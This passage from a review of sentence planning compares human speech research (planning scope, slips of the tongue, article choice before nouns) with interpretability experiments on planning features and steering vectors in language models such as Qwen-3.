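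An experiment by Zhao, Alario and Yang suggests otherwise. Speakers previewed both pictures without the colours that determined which sentence to use, so they could not have built either structure during the preview. Yet the usual difference in starting time between "the dog and the flower" and "the dog above the flower" disappeared. That makes ideas or words the more likely source of the delay. Nobody has fully reconciled the two findings.

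Eye movements suggest that speakers get a rough grasp of a whole event before they prepare the individual words. Griffin and Bock (2000) had people describe pictures of events, such as one person doing something to another. People's first glances took in the scene and did not predict the sentence. After that, they looked at the characters in the order they named them. Speakers can therefore have a rough grasp of the whole event while preparing only one noun at a time.

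### What makes the scope wider or narrower

Konopka studied why speakers prepare more words at some times than at others by changing how easy the sentence structure and the words were. In one experiment, 128 students described displays with sentences such as "The axe and the saw are above the cup". Related nouns compete, which slows retrieval. If speakers are already retrieving "saw" before they say "The", they should therefore start later than they would with an unrelated pair, such as an axe and a worm. Just before each display, the students described another display with a sentence that had either the same structure or a different one, such as "The bell is above the ladder and the mailbox".

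The related pair slowed speakers by 51 milliseconds after the same structure and by a negligible 8 milliseconds after a different one. The delay after the same structure appeared only when the sentence began with the more common word of the pair. When it began with the rarer word, the delay was 7 milliseconds. In a second experiment with 96 students, every sentence began with the rarer word, but some students had already produced that word in a separate task. For those students, the delay was 70 milliseconds after the same structure and 7 after a different one.

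Konopka concludes that speakers can plan two nouns ahead instead of one if they have recently used the same structure and the first word comes easily, but that an easy first word alone is not enough. Smith and Wheeldon (2001) had found that repeating a structure speeds up only the first phrase, and only when that phrase contains two nouns.

Konopka's evidence is less consistent than this summary. The interaction between relatedness, structure and ease of the first word held across items but not speakers in the first experiment, and across speakers but not items in the second. In the second experiment, related words also slowed speakers by 60 milliseconds when both the first word and the structure were unpractised, the case in which planning should have been narrowest. Konopka suggests that people who are stuck on a word sometimes look ahead for help.

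Time pressure has a clearer effect on how far ahead speakers plan. Ferreira and Swets gave 96 students addition problems such as 21 + 22 and asked a third of them to answer in the form "The answer is forty-three". These students could have said "The answer is" while still calculating, but they took about 2.3 seconds to start, the same as students who said only the number. A tens digit that was harder to calculate delayed the start by about 200 milliseconds, and a harder ones digit delayed it by about 270, whichever form the answer took. The students had therefore worked out both digits before they started speaking.

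In a second experiment, 50 students had to answer before a shrinking bar on the screen ran out, and they started much sooner. Harder problems now made them take longer to say the sentence as well as start later, so they were calculating partly before speaking and partly while speaking. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can plan while they talk, but that how much they do so is under their strategic control. Sums are unusual, though, because the speaker has to work out the answer and not just find a word for it. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how far people settle the content in advance than of how many words they have ready.

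Mental load has less consistent effects. People retrieve fewer words in advance when the required sentence type changes from trial to trial, according to Wagner, Jescheniak and Schriefers (2010). Swets, Jacovina and Gerrig (2014) asked people to use two-part sentences to tell a listener where to move pictured objects, such as a cat below a train and then a wheel above it. People with better working memory were more likely to look at the wheel before they began speaking, and they did not start any later. A follow-up in English, French and German did not reproduce the link with working memory.

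A harder task can even widen the scope of planning. Konopka and colleagues (2018) tracked the gaze of Dutch speakers with good English as they described events. The speakers spent longer on the event as a whole in English than in Dutch before focusing on the character they would mention first. People may start with less planned in their own language because they expect to find the next words in time.

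Age affects how speakers prepare words more than how they plan sentence structure. Hardy, Segaert and Wheeldon (2020), in *Healthy Aging and Sentence Production*, compared people aged 18 to 25 with people aged 64 to 80. When they saw no picture in advance, both groups started later if the sentence began with a coordinate phrase, which suggests that both planned the first phrase before speaking. Younger adults also started faster when they had seen the second picture in advance, whether or not it belonged to the first phrase. Older adults started faster only when it did. When it came after the first phrase, they made more errors, apparently because they found it hard to keep the extra word active without letting it interfere.

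### Writing compared with speech

Nearly all of this evidence comes from speech, whereas language models mostly learn from and produce written text. Writing differs from speech in ways that could lead people to plan either more or fewer words ahead. It is slower, so a writer who plans far ahead must remember the words for longer. The words already written stay visible, and a pause mid-sentence usually does no harm because the reader never sees it. If speakers plan a whole phrase mainly to avoid awkward silences, writers probably plan fewer words ahead.

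In *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production*, Roeser, Torrance and Baguley report three experiments, each with 32 people who described moving pictures both aloud and by typing. In both modes, people started later when the sentence began with a phrase like "Peter and the hat" than when it began with "Peter" alone. Planning the first phrase before starting therefore does not seem to be a by-product of the pressure to speak fluently. The team also varied how easily people could name the second object, but the results did not show that people had to retrieve "hat" before starting in either mode.

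Earlier and more preliminary work suggests that people may retrieve even fewer words ahead when writing than when speaking. Torrance and Nottbusch (2012) adapted Griffin's task and found that people rarely planned past the first noun, especially when writing. An older experiment on numbers shows that people can fit their planning closely to the form of the output. Brysbaert, Noël and Fias (1998) asked people to add a one-digit and a two-digit number. French speakers, who say "twenty-five", started about 56 milliseconds sooner with 21 + 4 than with 4 + 21. Dutch speakers, who say "five and twenty", started 51 milliseconds sooner with 4 + 21. When both groups typed the answer, the difference between them disappeared, because both languages put the tens first in digits.

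None of this measures how far ahead writers plan a paragraph. When people write longer texts, they pause more at the boundaries of sentences and clauses than inside them, which suggests that they do much of their planning there. The finished text doesn't show these pauses or any revisions, so the prose that language models learn from may be better planned than what its authors had in mind when they started typing.

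### A range for each level

Speakers do not always plan the same distance ahead. There is good evidence for both one word and one phrase as the minimum they prepare before they start talking, partly because researchers have measured different levels of planning under the same name. The evidence is weakest that speakers must prepare a whole clause, though they often do some planning that far ahead. The ranges below are for people describing simple pictures, mostly in English.

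| Level | Usually ready before the first sound | Can extend to |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A rough idea of the event or scene | The full content of the sentence, if the speaker has time |
| Sentence structure | The first phrase | Some of the following clause |
| Nouns | The first noun | Both nouns of a first phrase such as "the axe and the saw" |
| Verb | Often not ready | Ready early when other early choices depend on it |
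| Sounds | The first word, with any short unstressed words attached to it | Varies with the task |

The noun row covers a range of one to four words ahead. When a speaker says "The" in "The axe and the saw are above the cup", "axe" is one word ahead and "saw" is four. The range covers what speakers have to retrieve, or can easily retrieve, before they start. Slips of the tongue show that people sometimes have later words active too, so four words is not an upper limit on how far ahead words can be active.

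## Sound planning and slips of the tongue

A speaker who begins "The axe and the saw are above the cup" may have found the word "saw" but not yet assembled its sounds. Slips of the tongue gave psychologists early evidence that people plan words and sounds different distances ahead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces research on language production to a collection of adults' spontaneous slips that Rudolf Meringer and Carl Mayer published in 1895.

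### Sounds that come early or late

Slips that move a sound usually take one of three forms:

- Anticipation: the speaker says a later sound too early, then says it again in its proper place. Vousden and Maylor (2006), in *Speech Errors Across the Lifespan*, give the example "moot and mouth" for "foot and mouth".
- Perseveration: an earlier sound comes back where it does not belong, as in "foot and fouth".
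- Exchange: two sounds trade places, as in "mell wade" for "well made", which Zeng (2025) cites in *Simultaneous acquisition of multiple auditory motor transformations*.

The "m" in "moot" can't come from anything the speaker has already said. Its likely source is "mouth", two words ahead, so at least the first sound of "mouth" was active while the speaker was still trying to say "foot". The pattern across many slips is too regular to be a coincidence, though any single slip might be one. Vousden and Maylor note that sounds interact mostly with nearby sounds and almost always with ones in the same position in the syllable. In "moot", for example, the first sound of "mouth" replaces the first sound of "foot".

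An exchange gives the same evidence, since the "m" of "made" must already have been active for the speaker to say "mell". A perseveration shows only that a spoken sound has stayed active. Substitutions such as "military" for "government", which Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) collected in *SPACER*, are weaker evidence of how far ahead speakers plan, because the wrong word need not come from later in the sentence.

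Slips are also evidence against the simplest theory of how people order sounds, in which each sound triggers the next. If that were true, a mistaken "m" should trigger whatever usually follows "m", yet speakers carry on with the rest of the intended phrase. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, a study of the amnesic patient H.M., proposes that speakers activate units by category. On this account, an anticipation occurs when an upcoming sound or word is more strongly primed than the intended one in the same category.

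### Why words travel further than sounds

Garrett noticed that words trade places over longer distances than sounds do. In "put the oven in the bread", the two nouns come from different phrases. Words that trade places usually belong to the same grammatical category, and UCLA's *Speech planning* (2017), a set of phonetics class notes, adds that they tend to come from the same clause. Sounds mostly trade places between neighbouring words, whatever their categories, as in "mell wade" for "well made", where "well" is an adverb and "made" is a verb form.

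Garrett attributed the difference to the functional and positional levels of grammatical encoding. At the functional level, several words of a clause are active together before their sounds are in place, so a noun can end up in another noun's role, perhaps several words away. At the positional level, the speaker works on a shorter stretch and fits sounds into an ordered frame. Grammatical roles no longer matter there, so a sound can land in any nearby word. On this account, a speaker can have "saw" ready as a noun four words ahead while assembling sounds only for the next word or two.

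Another of Garrett's examples supports the idea of a frame. Someone who meant "She's already packed two trunks" said "She's already trunked two packs". "Pack" and "trunk" changed places, but the endings "-ed" and "-s" stayed in place. The endings seem to have been part of the frame before the speaker filled in the word stems.

The difference in distance is weaker evidence for two levels than it seems. Many phrases contain only one noun, so if nouns trade places only with other nouns, they will often cross a phrase boundary. But this cannot explain why sounds rarely move as far. Bock and Levelt draw conclusions about normal speech from slips because slips are strongly constrained, and distance is only one of the constraints.

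### How past, present and future sounds compete

Gary Dell, Lisa Burger and William Svec (1997) asked what decides whether a slip comes from the past or the future. They used the anticipatory proportion, which compares the number of anticipations $A$ with the number of perseverations $P$:

$$AP = \frac{A}{A + P}$$

A speaker who makes 30 anticipations and 10 perseverations has an anticipatory proportion of 30/40, or 0.75. Vousden and Maylor report the same proportion for a collection of slips in ordinary English conversation. They also report 0.32 for a man with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, so about two thirds of his errors of these two kinds were perseverations.

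The model of Dell, Burger and Svec contains a plan for the phrase and three units that stand for past, present and future sounds. The plan connects to the sounds with strength $w$, which grows as the speaker learns the phrase. A frame then multiplies the plan's input by 1 for the present sound, by 0 for the past one, and by a small fraction $b$ for the future one. The present sound therefore receives $w$ and the future sound $bw$. The past sound receives no new input, but it keeps some activation from when the speaker said it, which fades with time.

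Slips happen because the past and future sounds compete with the present one. The tendency to anticipate depends on the ratio of future to present activation, and the tendency to perseverate on the ratio of past to present. The table gives invented values for a phrase before and after practice. It sets $b$ to 0.1 and simplifies the model by fixing the leftover activation at 0.05 and treating slips as proportional to the ratios.

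| | New phrase ($w$ = 0.5) | Practised phrase ($w$ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Past sound | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Present sound | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Future sound | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Past ÷ present | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Future ÷ present | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Anticipatory proportion | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Practice strengthens the present sound, so leftover activation from past sounds matters less and the speaker makes fewer slips. It strengthens the future sound by the same factor, so anticipations make up a larger share of the remaining slips. According to the model, this share should therefore rise whenever the overall error rate falls, whatever the cause.

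Dell, Burger and Svec tested this with tongue twisters such as "chef's sooty shoe soles", whose four words alternate between two similar opening sounds. "Sef's sooty" is an anticipation, and "shoe sholes" is a perseveration. "Shooty" could be either, because an "sh" comes before and after it. At first people made many errors, a large proportion of them perseverations. As they repeated the phrases, they made fewer errors, and most of these were anticipations. Speaking more slowly had the same effect. In the model, more time between sounds lets the leftover activation fade.

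Vousden and Maylor used the same kind of task to see whether the rule holds across ages. Twenty children aged eight or nine, 20 aged eleven and 20 students repeated twelve tongue twisters to a metronome, at 1.73 or 2.83 words a second. The youngest children made 18.9 errors per 100 words, the older children 8.0 and the students 4.4. The students also had a higher anticipatory proportion than either group of children, as the model predicts. In a second experiment, people aged 65 to 84 differed little from students in errors or anticipatory proportion at the slow speed. Most of the older people could not keep up at the fast speed, so the experiment could not show what slips they make when speaking that quickly.

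Vousden and Maylor fitted a straight line relating the anticipatory proportion to the logarithm of the error rate across nine combinations of age group and speed. With base-10 logarithms and errors counted per word, their line gives a proportion of about 0.71 at one error per 100 words and 0.46 at ten. The line from Dell, Burger and Svec gives 0.57 and 0.38. Both lines fall as errors become more frequent, but the correlation in the newer data is only −0.62, and some of the nine points come from the same people. The two lines differ more at the lower error rates of ordinary talk. At one slip per 1,000 words, the older line predicts 0.76, very near the 0.75 in the conversational data, while the newer one predicts an implausible 0.97.

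The data also fit other explanations. In a model by Vousden, Brown and Harley (2000), neighbouring sounds are active together because a changing internal signal cues each one, and the speaker suppresses each sound after saying it. When the signal is noisy, it cues the correct sound only weakly, and the speaker can repeat a sound that was just suppressed. The model therefore also predicts more perseverations when errors are common. Martin and Dell (2004), in *Perseverations and Anticipations in Aphasia*, attribute both kinds of slip to a faulty mechanism for keeping speech in order, part of which turns off what the speaker has already said.

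A similar rule holds outside language. Vousden and Maylor cite studies in which more skilled pianists played fewer wrong notes, and a larger share of those were notes due later in the piece. Playing faster, however, did not lower that share. In several skills, practice seems to increase the share of errors that are anticipations, but the effect of speed may be specific to speech.

### How many sounds are ready before speech starts

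Slips do not show how much a speaker has to assemble before making the first sound. Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri (1997) studied this in Dutch, using sentences such as "Ik zoek het water" ("I seek the water"). Their unit was the phonological word, a content word plus any short unstressed words that attach to it in speech. In Dutch, "het" attaches to the verb, so the sentence has two phonological words, "ik zoek het" and "water".

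When people had prepared a sentence and waited for a signal, they started speaking later if it contained more phonological words, but adding the Dutch word "het" made no difference. When they had to build the sentence on the spot, their starting time depended on how complex the first phonological word was. Wheeldon and Lahiri concluded that speakers normally need to assemble the sounds of only one phonological word before starting.

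Antje Meyer's 1996 experiments on sentences about an arrow and a bag support the same conclusion. Distractors related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence. Distractors that sounded like a noun reliably helped people start sooner only when they resembled the first noun. People had apparently found both words before speaking but assembled the sounds of only the first. Garrett saw the same difference in scale between word and sound planning in slips of the tongue.

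Markus Damian and Nicolas Dumay (2007) found that speakers planned sounds further ahead in a shorter phrase. According to UCLA's notes on their experiments, the distractors shared opening or closing sounds with the picture's name, as "basil" and "squirrel" do with "barrel". Both kinds of overlap helped, so people had prepared the whole word. People also started "the green clock" sooner when the distractor ended with the same sounds as "clock". In a further experiment without distractors, they started phrases sooner when the adjective and noun shared an opening sound, as in "the blue bottle".

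In Damian and Dumay's experiments, half of the participants got a warning message and a tone if they took too long. They responded faster, but the benefit from shared sounds did not shrink significantly, although it tended slightly in that direction in the last experiment. Damian and Dumay concluded that people prepare at least two phonological words even under time pressure. In Ferreira and Swets's addition problems, by contrast, a deadline led people to start speaking before they had worked out the whole answer. It may be easier to postpone finding an answer than assembling the sounds of a familiar word. Damian and Dumay suggest that natural speech could be different, because speakers also have to work out what to say and how to structure it.

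Other studies of short phrases disagree. UCLA's notes list English experiments in which people had prepared the sounds of the noun in "the green plane", and even of the verb in "the orange girl walks", before speaking. In a German study of adjective-noun phrases, a distractor that sounded like the noun did not help. One that sounded like the adjective helped reliably only if it matched the first syllable, which suggests that some people start talking with a single syllable ready. Speakers with fewer hesitations or restarts also benefited from a match with the adjective's second syllable.

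In another experiment, a distractor that sounded like the noun delayed phrases made of an article, an adjective and a noun, but sped up shorter phrases. The competition in Dell's model suggests that extra activation for the noun's sounds would help once the speaker reached the noun, but could interfere with the adjective before that. If so, a study that finds no effect from the later word may be averaging help and interference, and is weak evidence about how far ahead speakers plan.

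A speaker can hold more than one or two words' worth of sounds when the task calls for it. In *Speech serial control in healthy speakers and speakers with hypokinetic or ataxic dysarthria* (Reilly and Spencer, 2013), people said meaningless sequences of one to five syllables, such as "ma ka na ha da", as if each were a single word. Earlier studies had found that people start longer sequences later and leave longer gaps between the syllables, because there are more items to load and choose from. In five people with speech problems caused by damage to the cerebellum, the gaps did not grow with length. Reilly and Spencer think these speakers could load fewer syllables in advance. These results give some idea of how many sounds a speaker can store, but everyday speech may use much less of that capacity.

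Recordings from single neurons give the most direct evidence of how speakers prepare sounds before saying them. Arjun Khanna and colleagues (2024) recorded individual cells in the prefrontal cortex of people who were awake during brain surgery and describing pictured scenes. Some cells responded to particular groups of sounds in the word the person was about to say, and others to its syllables or to its prefixes and suffixes. The researchers could predict these parts of the word from the cells' activity in the few hundred milliseconds before the person said it. Because the study focused on the upcoming word, it confirms that the word's sounds are ready in advance but doesn't show how far ahead speakers can plan sounds. The recordings also come from very few patients and only one area of the brain.

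Moving the mouth, the last stage of speaking, complicates all of these measures. Zeng points out that speakers may round their lips for a coming "oo" before the syllable that contains it, so some preparation for later sounds is audible even in fluent speech. When people repeat "cop top", they sometimes make the "t" and "k" movements at once, although a listener may hear only one. Mooshammer, Tiede and colleagues (2019) note that models with separate planning and execution stages leave it unclear which errors arise at which stage. A slip such as "moot and mouth" still requires the "m" to be available early, but a half-formed "t" may arise during movement.

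### What a slip would look like in a language model

Text models seem unlikely to make slips like "mell wade". They write in tokens, many common words are a single token, and nothing in their design assembles a word from its sounds. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) based a prediction on this in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures and text, and had it name 175 pictures from a clinical test. They then compared its answers with those of 88 people with aphasia to see whether each kind of answer came up on the same pictures.

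The model and the patients agreed moderately on six of eight kinds of answer, including correct ones and confusions of meaning such as "dog" for "cat", with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were about 0.11 for real words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and about 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it, both too small to distinguish from zero. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that producing words involves separate stages for meaning and sound, and that the model lacks the stage for sound.

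The boundary is less sharp than that conclusion implies. The model did agree with the patients on invented words that resemble the target in sound, which is hard to explain if it has no information about sounds. The uncertainty range for confusions of meaning, 0.17 to 0.46, also overlaps with the range for words that only sound alike, −0.04 to 0.26. Text models do represent sounds, since Hanna and Ameisen found features for vowels and final consonants in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, when the models completed rhymes. A model can use such information to choose a word without building the word out of sounds. In any case, the picture-naming test requires only one word at a time, so no later word could intrude.

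In text models, early words are more promising to study than early sounds. Hanna and Ameisen identified features that represent a planned word, such as "accountant", and boosted them while the models continued the openings of unrelated children's stories. The boosted models often wrote the word, but much less often put "a" or "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen argue from this that the feature for a planned word raises the probability of its article only indirectly, through other features that respond to the planned word and promote the article.

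The result resembles an anticipation. In the terms of Dell's model, the boost increases the activation of a future word but not of the words that should lead up to it. But Hanna and Ameisen counted how often "a" or "an" came just before the word, and a missing article is not always an error, since "the accountant" and "her accountant" are both fine. The stories also had no place reserved for an accountant. In a human slip, the word that comes early has a proper place later in the same sentence, and after an anticipation the speaker usually reaches that place.

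In a related experiment, Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for words such as "night" and "dream" to three, five or seven times their normal strength. Moderate boosts sometimes produced a suitable phrase, as when a story about a girl named Mia continued with "She saw a cat in the night". Boosts that were too strong put the word where it did not fit or made the model write nothing else, as in "there was a day when all the day of day day day". Even in the largest model they tested, at most a tenth of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it. The failures show that an overactive word can displace what should come before it, but healthy speakers do not repeat words in this way. The repeats look more like perseverations than anticipations, and may arise because the boost stays on after the model has written the word.

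Neither experiment is comparable to the tongue-twister studies. A fair comparison would need a model that says several words in a row, makes errors of its own and has a correct place for each sound. Speech models that generate audio as a long series of short tokens fit this description better than text models, since one sound can take up several tokens and could come out in the wrong place.

An experimenter could have people and such a model say the same tongue twisters, then add noise to the model's activations until it made as many errors as each group of people, say 4, 8 and 19 per 100 words. Matching the error rates matters because the anticipatory proportion depends on them. Listeners who did not know which recordings came from the model would sort the errors. If each wrong sound came from a randomly chosen other word in a four-word phrase, half would come from later words, for an anticipatory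 proportion of 0.5. If the model prepares sounds as people do, its proportion should be above 0.5 when errors are rare and fall as the noise increases.

A high proportion would not be enough to show planning, because the model could simply read the later words in the written phrase. The second part of the experiment would therefore use sentences that the model has to finish itself, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "accountant" appears nowhere in the input. With a text model, the researcher could check, without waiting for a slip, whether "accountant" is more likely immediately after "is" than an equally common word such as "gardener", and whether the difference grows with noise. The researcher could then suppress the "accountant" feature to test what causes the difference. If the difference disappears, the early word came from the plan, but if it remains, the model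 was probably responding only to the topic of bookkeeping.

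## Words whose form depends on a later word

English speakers say "an accountant" but "a gardener" because the article's form depends on the first sound of the next word. When that word is the noun, the article can show whether a speaker or a model had already planned some aspect of the noun. Responses are easy to score because the only options are "a" and "an", and the case closely fits the definition of backward planning.

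A correct "a" is weak evidence of planning, though, because "a" is much more common than "an". Smith (2016), in *A unified constraint-based account of the English indefinite article*, counted about 56,000 articles directly before a noun or adjective in the Switchboard telephone conversations. Only 4,310 of them needed to be "an", so someone who always said "a" would have been right 92% of the time. Cases that need "an" are more informative, but a model could have learned "an" as a pattern in the text, so researchers also have to look inside the network.

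### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B) parameters on three tasks. The a/an task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which need "an". The researchers put one completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", before each description because the models otherwise did not pick up the pattern. The is/are task has 360 small subtraction problems about animals. The el/la task has 411 Spanish descriptions, such as "the sea animal with eight tentacles is", which should continue with "el pulpo" (the octopus).

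They measured recall, which is how often a model produced a given form when that form was needed. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", so the table shows recall for the rarer form in each task.

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | "an": zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B to above 0.8 at 14B |
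| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | "is": poor below 8B, perfect from 8B |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The small models could do the subtraction, so their failure wasn't because the sums were too hard. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model and a 32B one tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", which was grammatical but gave the wrong answer to the sum. These results don't show that the small models had worked out the number before the verb, since they could have done the subtraction afterwards.

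### From "accountant" to "an"

In the 14B model's attribution graph for the prompt about financial records, features for accounting are active at the last word, "is". They activate features that make the word "accountant", or its first piece "acc", more likely as output. These in turn activate features that promote the article, making "an" the most likely output. The accounting features seem to be the ones that represent the word in any text, rather than features specific to planning.

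To test the graph, Hanna and Ameisen picked out planning features automatically. They counted a feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed.

In cases that needed "an", removing the features made the correct article less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect in cases that needed "a", as one would expect if "a" is the default and a planned noun matters mainly when it has to override that default. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often get "an" wrong. In those two models, far fewer planning features were active on failed prompts than on successful ones, so they seem to fail partly because the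 noun is not active strongly enough in time. The two smallest models had few planning features on any prompt.

To check whether the "accountant" feature raises "an" directly, the researchers also repeated the changes with all other features frozen. Removing the planning features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore runs through the intermediate features that promote the article, as the graph indicates.

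One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word made up of several tokens. Choosing "an" would then be like starting to spell the word, which isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is much less likely to be stored as a unit. The reply is reasonable, but "is" and "1" are also adjacent, so it doesn't show planning over a longer distance. A stronger test would put an adjective between the article and the noun. The article in "a trained accountant" has to fit "trained", but a model that had merely stored "an accountant" would tend to choose "an".

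They also tried Chinese, where a measure word must come between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the expected noun and activated those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. With other features frozen, the effect was about half as large. This direct effect was still larger than in English, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

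In all of these cases, the planned word comes immediately after the word whose form it determines. These cases therefore show planning only one word beyond the word being produced, and the smaller models do not reliably plan even that far.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues instead changed the answer and observed the effect on "a" and "an". They chose ten pairs of nouns of the same kind that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart", and used each pair in both directions to make 20 ordered pairs. They wrote questions that strongly suggested each noun, and neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

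They computed a steering vector for each pair and added it to a new question at the last word, the question mark, or the line break after the question mark, whichever worked best. That was usually the last word, but it was the question mark for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions.

Steering towards "whale" on a question about elephants made "whale" more frequent, though far less frequent than when the question was about whales. Answers also contained "an" less often and "a" more often when the steering vector pointed to a noun beginning with a consonant, and the reverse when it pointed to one beginning with a vowel. This held in all 23 models tested, the smallest of which had one billion parameters.

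The article count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector computed from "elephant" and "whale" questions may carry information about the article itself. If the vector contained something like "the answer starts with *an*", it would change the article directly, not through the noun. Maar and colleagues examined this possibility in a small experiment on verbs with Google's Gemma3 27B. The model answered questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and its answer was already started with "Now there".

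- On questions whose answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3.
- On questions whose answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9% of cases and the number to 1 in 9%. On the question about the keys, the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time.

Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never produced "1", so the change in verb alone does not explain the change in number. The researchers conclude that, at least in some cases, the vector carried the planned answer and the model used it for both words. The evidence is thin because each answer had only ten test questions and, if they counted equally, the question about the keys accounts for nearly all the changes to "is". The first result also shows that a steering vector can change the earlier word without changing the later one, and the same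 effect would undermine the article count.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about small models

Hanna and Ameisen found that their two smallest models always wrote "a", while Maar and colleagues found an effect on the article in every model, including small ones from the same Qwen-3 family. Most of this difference probably arises because Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chooses "an" unaided, while Maar and colleagues tested whether intervening on the model changes the proportions of "a" and "an".

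Suppose a small model gives "an" a probability of 0.4 on a question about elephants, and steering it towards "whale" lowers that to 0.1. If "a" is the likeliest next word in both cases, a researcher who records only the likeliest word will see no sign of planning. Sampling many answers would show the share of "an" dropping from about 40% to 10%.

The materials also differed. Maar and colleagues started from 100 nouns and kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, which left 20 very common nouns, half beginning with a vowel. Their prompt opened with two solved examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the model had just seen both forms. In the a/an task, fewer than a quarter of the answers needed "an", and the single example before each description would have shown "a" about three times in four. Such a prompt gives little help to a small model that strongly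 favours "a".

The results are therefore compatible. In small models, a very obvious noun can probably influence the article a little, but without help the influence is too weak to overcome the default. The unaided test is better evidence of what a model does when it writes normally.

### How speakers choose between "a" and "an"

People also default to "a". In Smith's counts, speakers wrongly said "a" before a vowel 230 times and wrongly said "an" before a consonant only 13 times. When "an" was needed, they used it about 95% of the time. But when they said "uh" or "um" between the article and a word beginning with a vowel, they used "a" in 19 of 21 cases, as in "a, um, apple", even though "uh" and "um" also begin with vowels.

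Speakers who hesitate after "a" have probably committed to the article before the sounds of the next word were ready. They also tend to pronounce it in its full form, "ay", which suggests that it has not yet attached to a following word. The minimum planning scope in these cases is zero words beyond the article, and speakers occasionally say "a apple" as a result.

In fluent speech, the article can change to fit a slip of the tongue. Victoria Fromkin collected more than 600 errors over three years. *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (Fromkin, 1971) reports a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The "m" moved to the earlier word, and "an" became "a". The article also changed when "a current argument" became "an arrent curgument" and when "an ice cream cone" became "a kice ream cone".

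If speakers chose the article when they chose the noun, the first slip should have come out as "an meeting arathon". Fromkin argues that the sounds must have moved before the speaker adjusted the article, and that both steps came before the instructions went to the muscles. General rules of English pronunciation cannot explain the adjustment, because the same vowel can come before another vowel in "America is". The examples are few, and someone collecting slips by ear may mishear the article as the expected one, so they are better evidence that the adjustment happens than that it always happens.

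On this account, an English speaker needs to plan sounds only one word ahead to choose the article, because the choice depends on the first sound of the next word. Sounds from later words may also be active. In the speech error "a meeting arathon", for "an eating marathon", the "m" that determined the article came from "marathon", two words after it.

The order is different in Qwen-3. Features for a whole word lead the model to choose the article, and it can't change "an" after writing it. If something then displaces "accountant", the model must either choose another word that fits "an" or write an ungrammatical phrase. A speaker who mixes up sounds can still change the article if the mix-up happens before they say the article.

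Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010), in *A purple giraffe is faster than a purple elephant*, report the human version of the adjective test. The article in both phrases depends only on "purple", yet people start saying "a purple giraffe" sooner than "a purple elephant". "Elephant" on its own would take "an", which seems to interfere with the choice of "a". The noun was therefore already active before people said the article, and can have an influence from two words ahead. The result doesn't show that speakers must wait for the noun, because "purple" is enough to determine the article.

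### Articles that depend on gender

In many languages the article also depends on the noun's grammatical gender. Dutch has "de tafel" (the table) but "het huis" (the house), and the article stays the same when an adjective comes between, as in "het groene huis" (the green house). A Dutch speaker therefore has to retrieve the noun's entry, where its gender is stored, before saying "het", but doesn't need the noun's sounds yet. For "het groene huis", the minimum planning scope at the word level is two words ahead.

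In a 1993 picture-word interference experiment by Herbert Schriefers, Dutch speakers described coloured pictures while ignoring a printed noun. Their phrases began with an article or adjective whose form depends on the noun's gender. They started speaking later when the printed and pictured nouns differed in gender, which fits the idea that people select the noun's gender before they begin. Researchers have since argued over whether the delay comes from competition between the two genders or between the two articles.

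In 1999, Michele Miozzo and Alfonso Caramazza did not find this delay in Italian. Italian articles depend on the noun's gender and on the next sound, so "the student" is "lo studente" but "the good student" is "il bravo studente". Miozzo and Caramazza proposed that Italian speakers choose the article late, once the sounds of the next word are available and any competition over gender has passed. This explanation fits Fromkin's slips, in which speakers also choose the article after the sounds.

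The Spanish task is the closest equivalent for language models, but Hanna and Ameisen had the least success with it. Removing or boosting the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them on these prompts. The ones they found responded to the English version of the planned word, and English nouns have no gender. An "octopus" feature might determine the next noun's meaning, but the model would still need the gender of "pulpo" to choose "el". The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese. If so, these results are weak evidence about whether gender is harder to plan for than sound.

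## Planning the verb when it comes last

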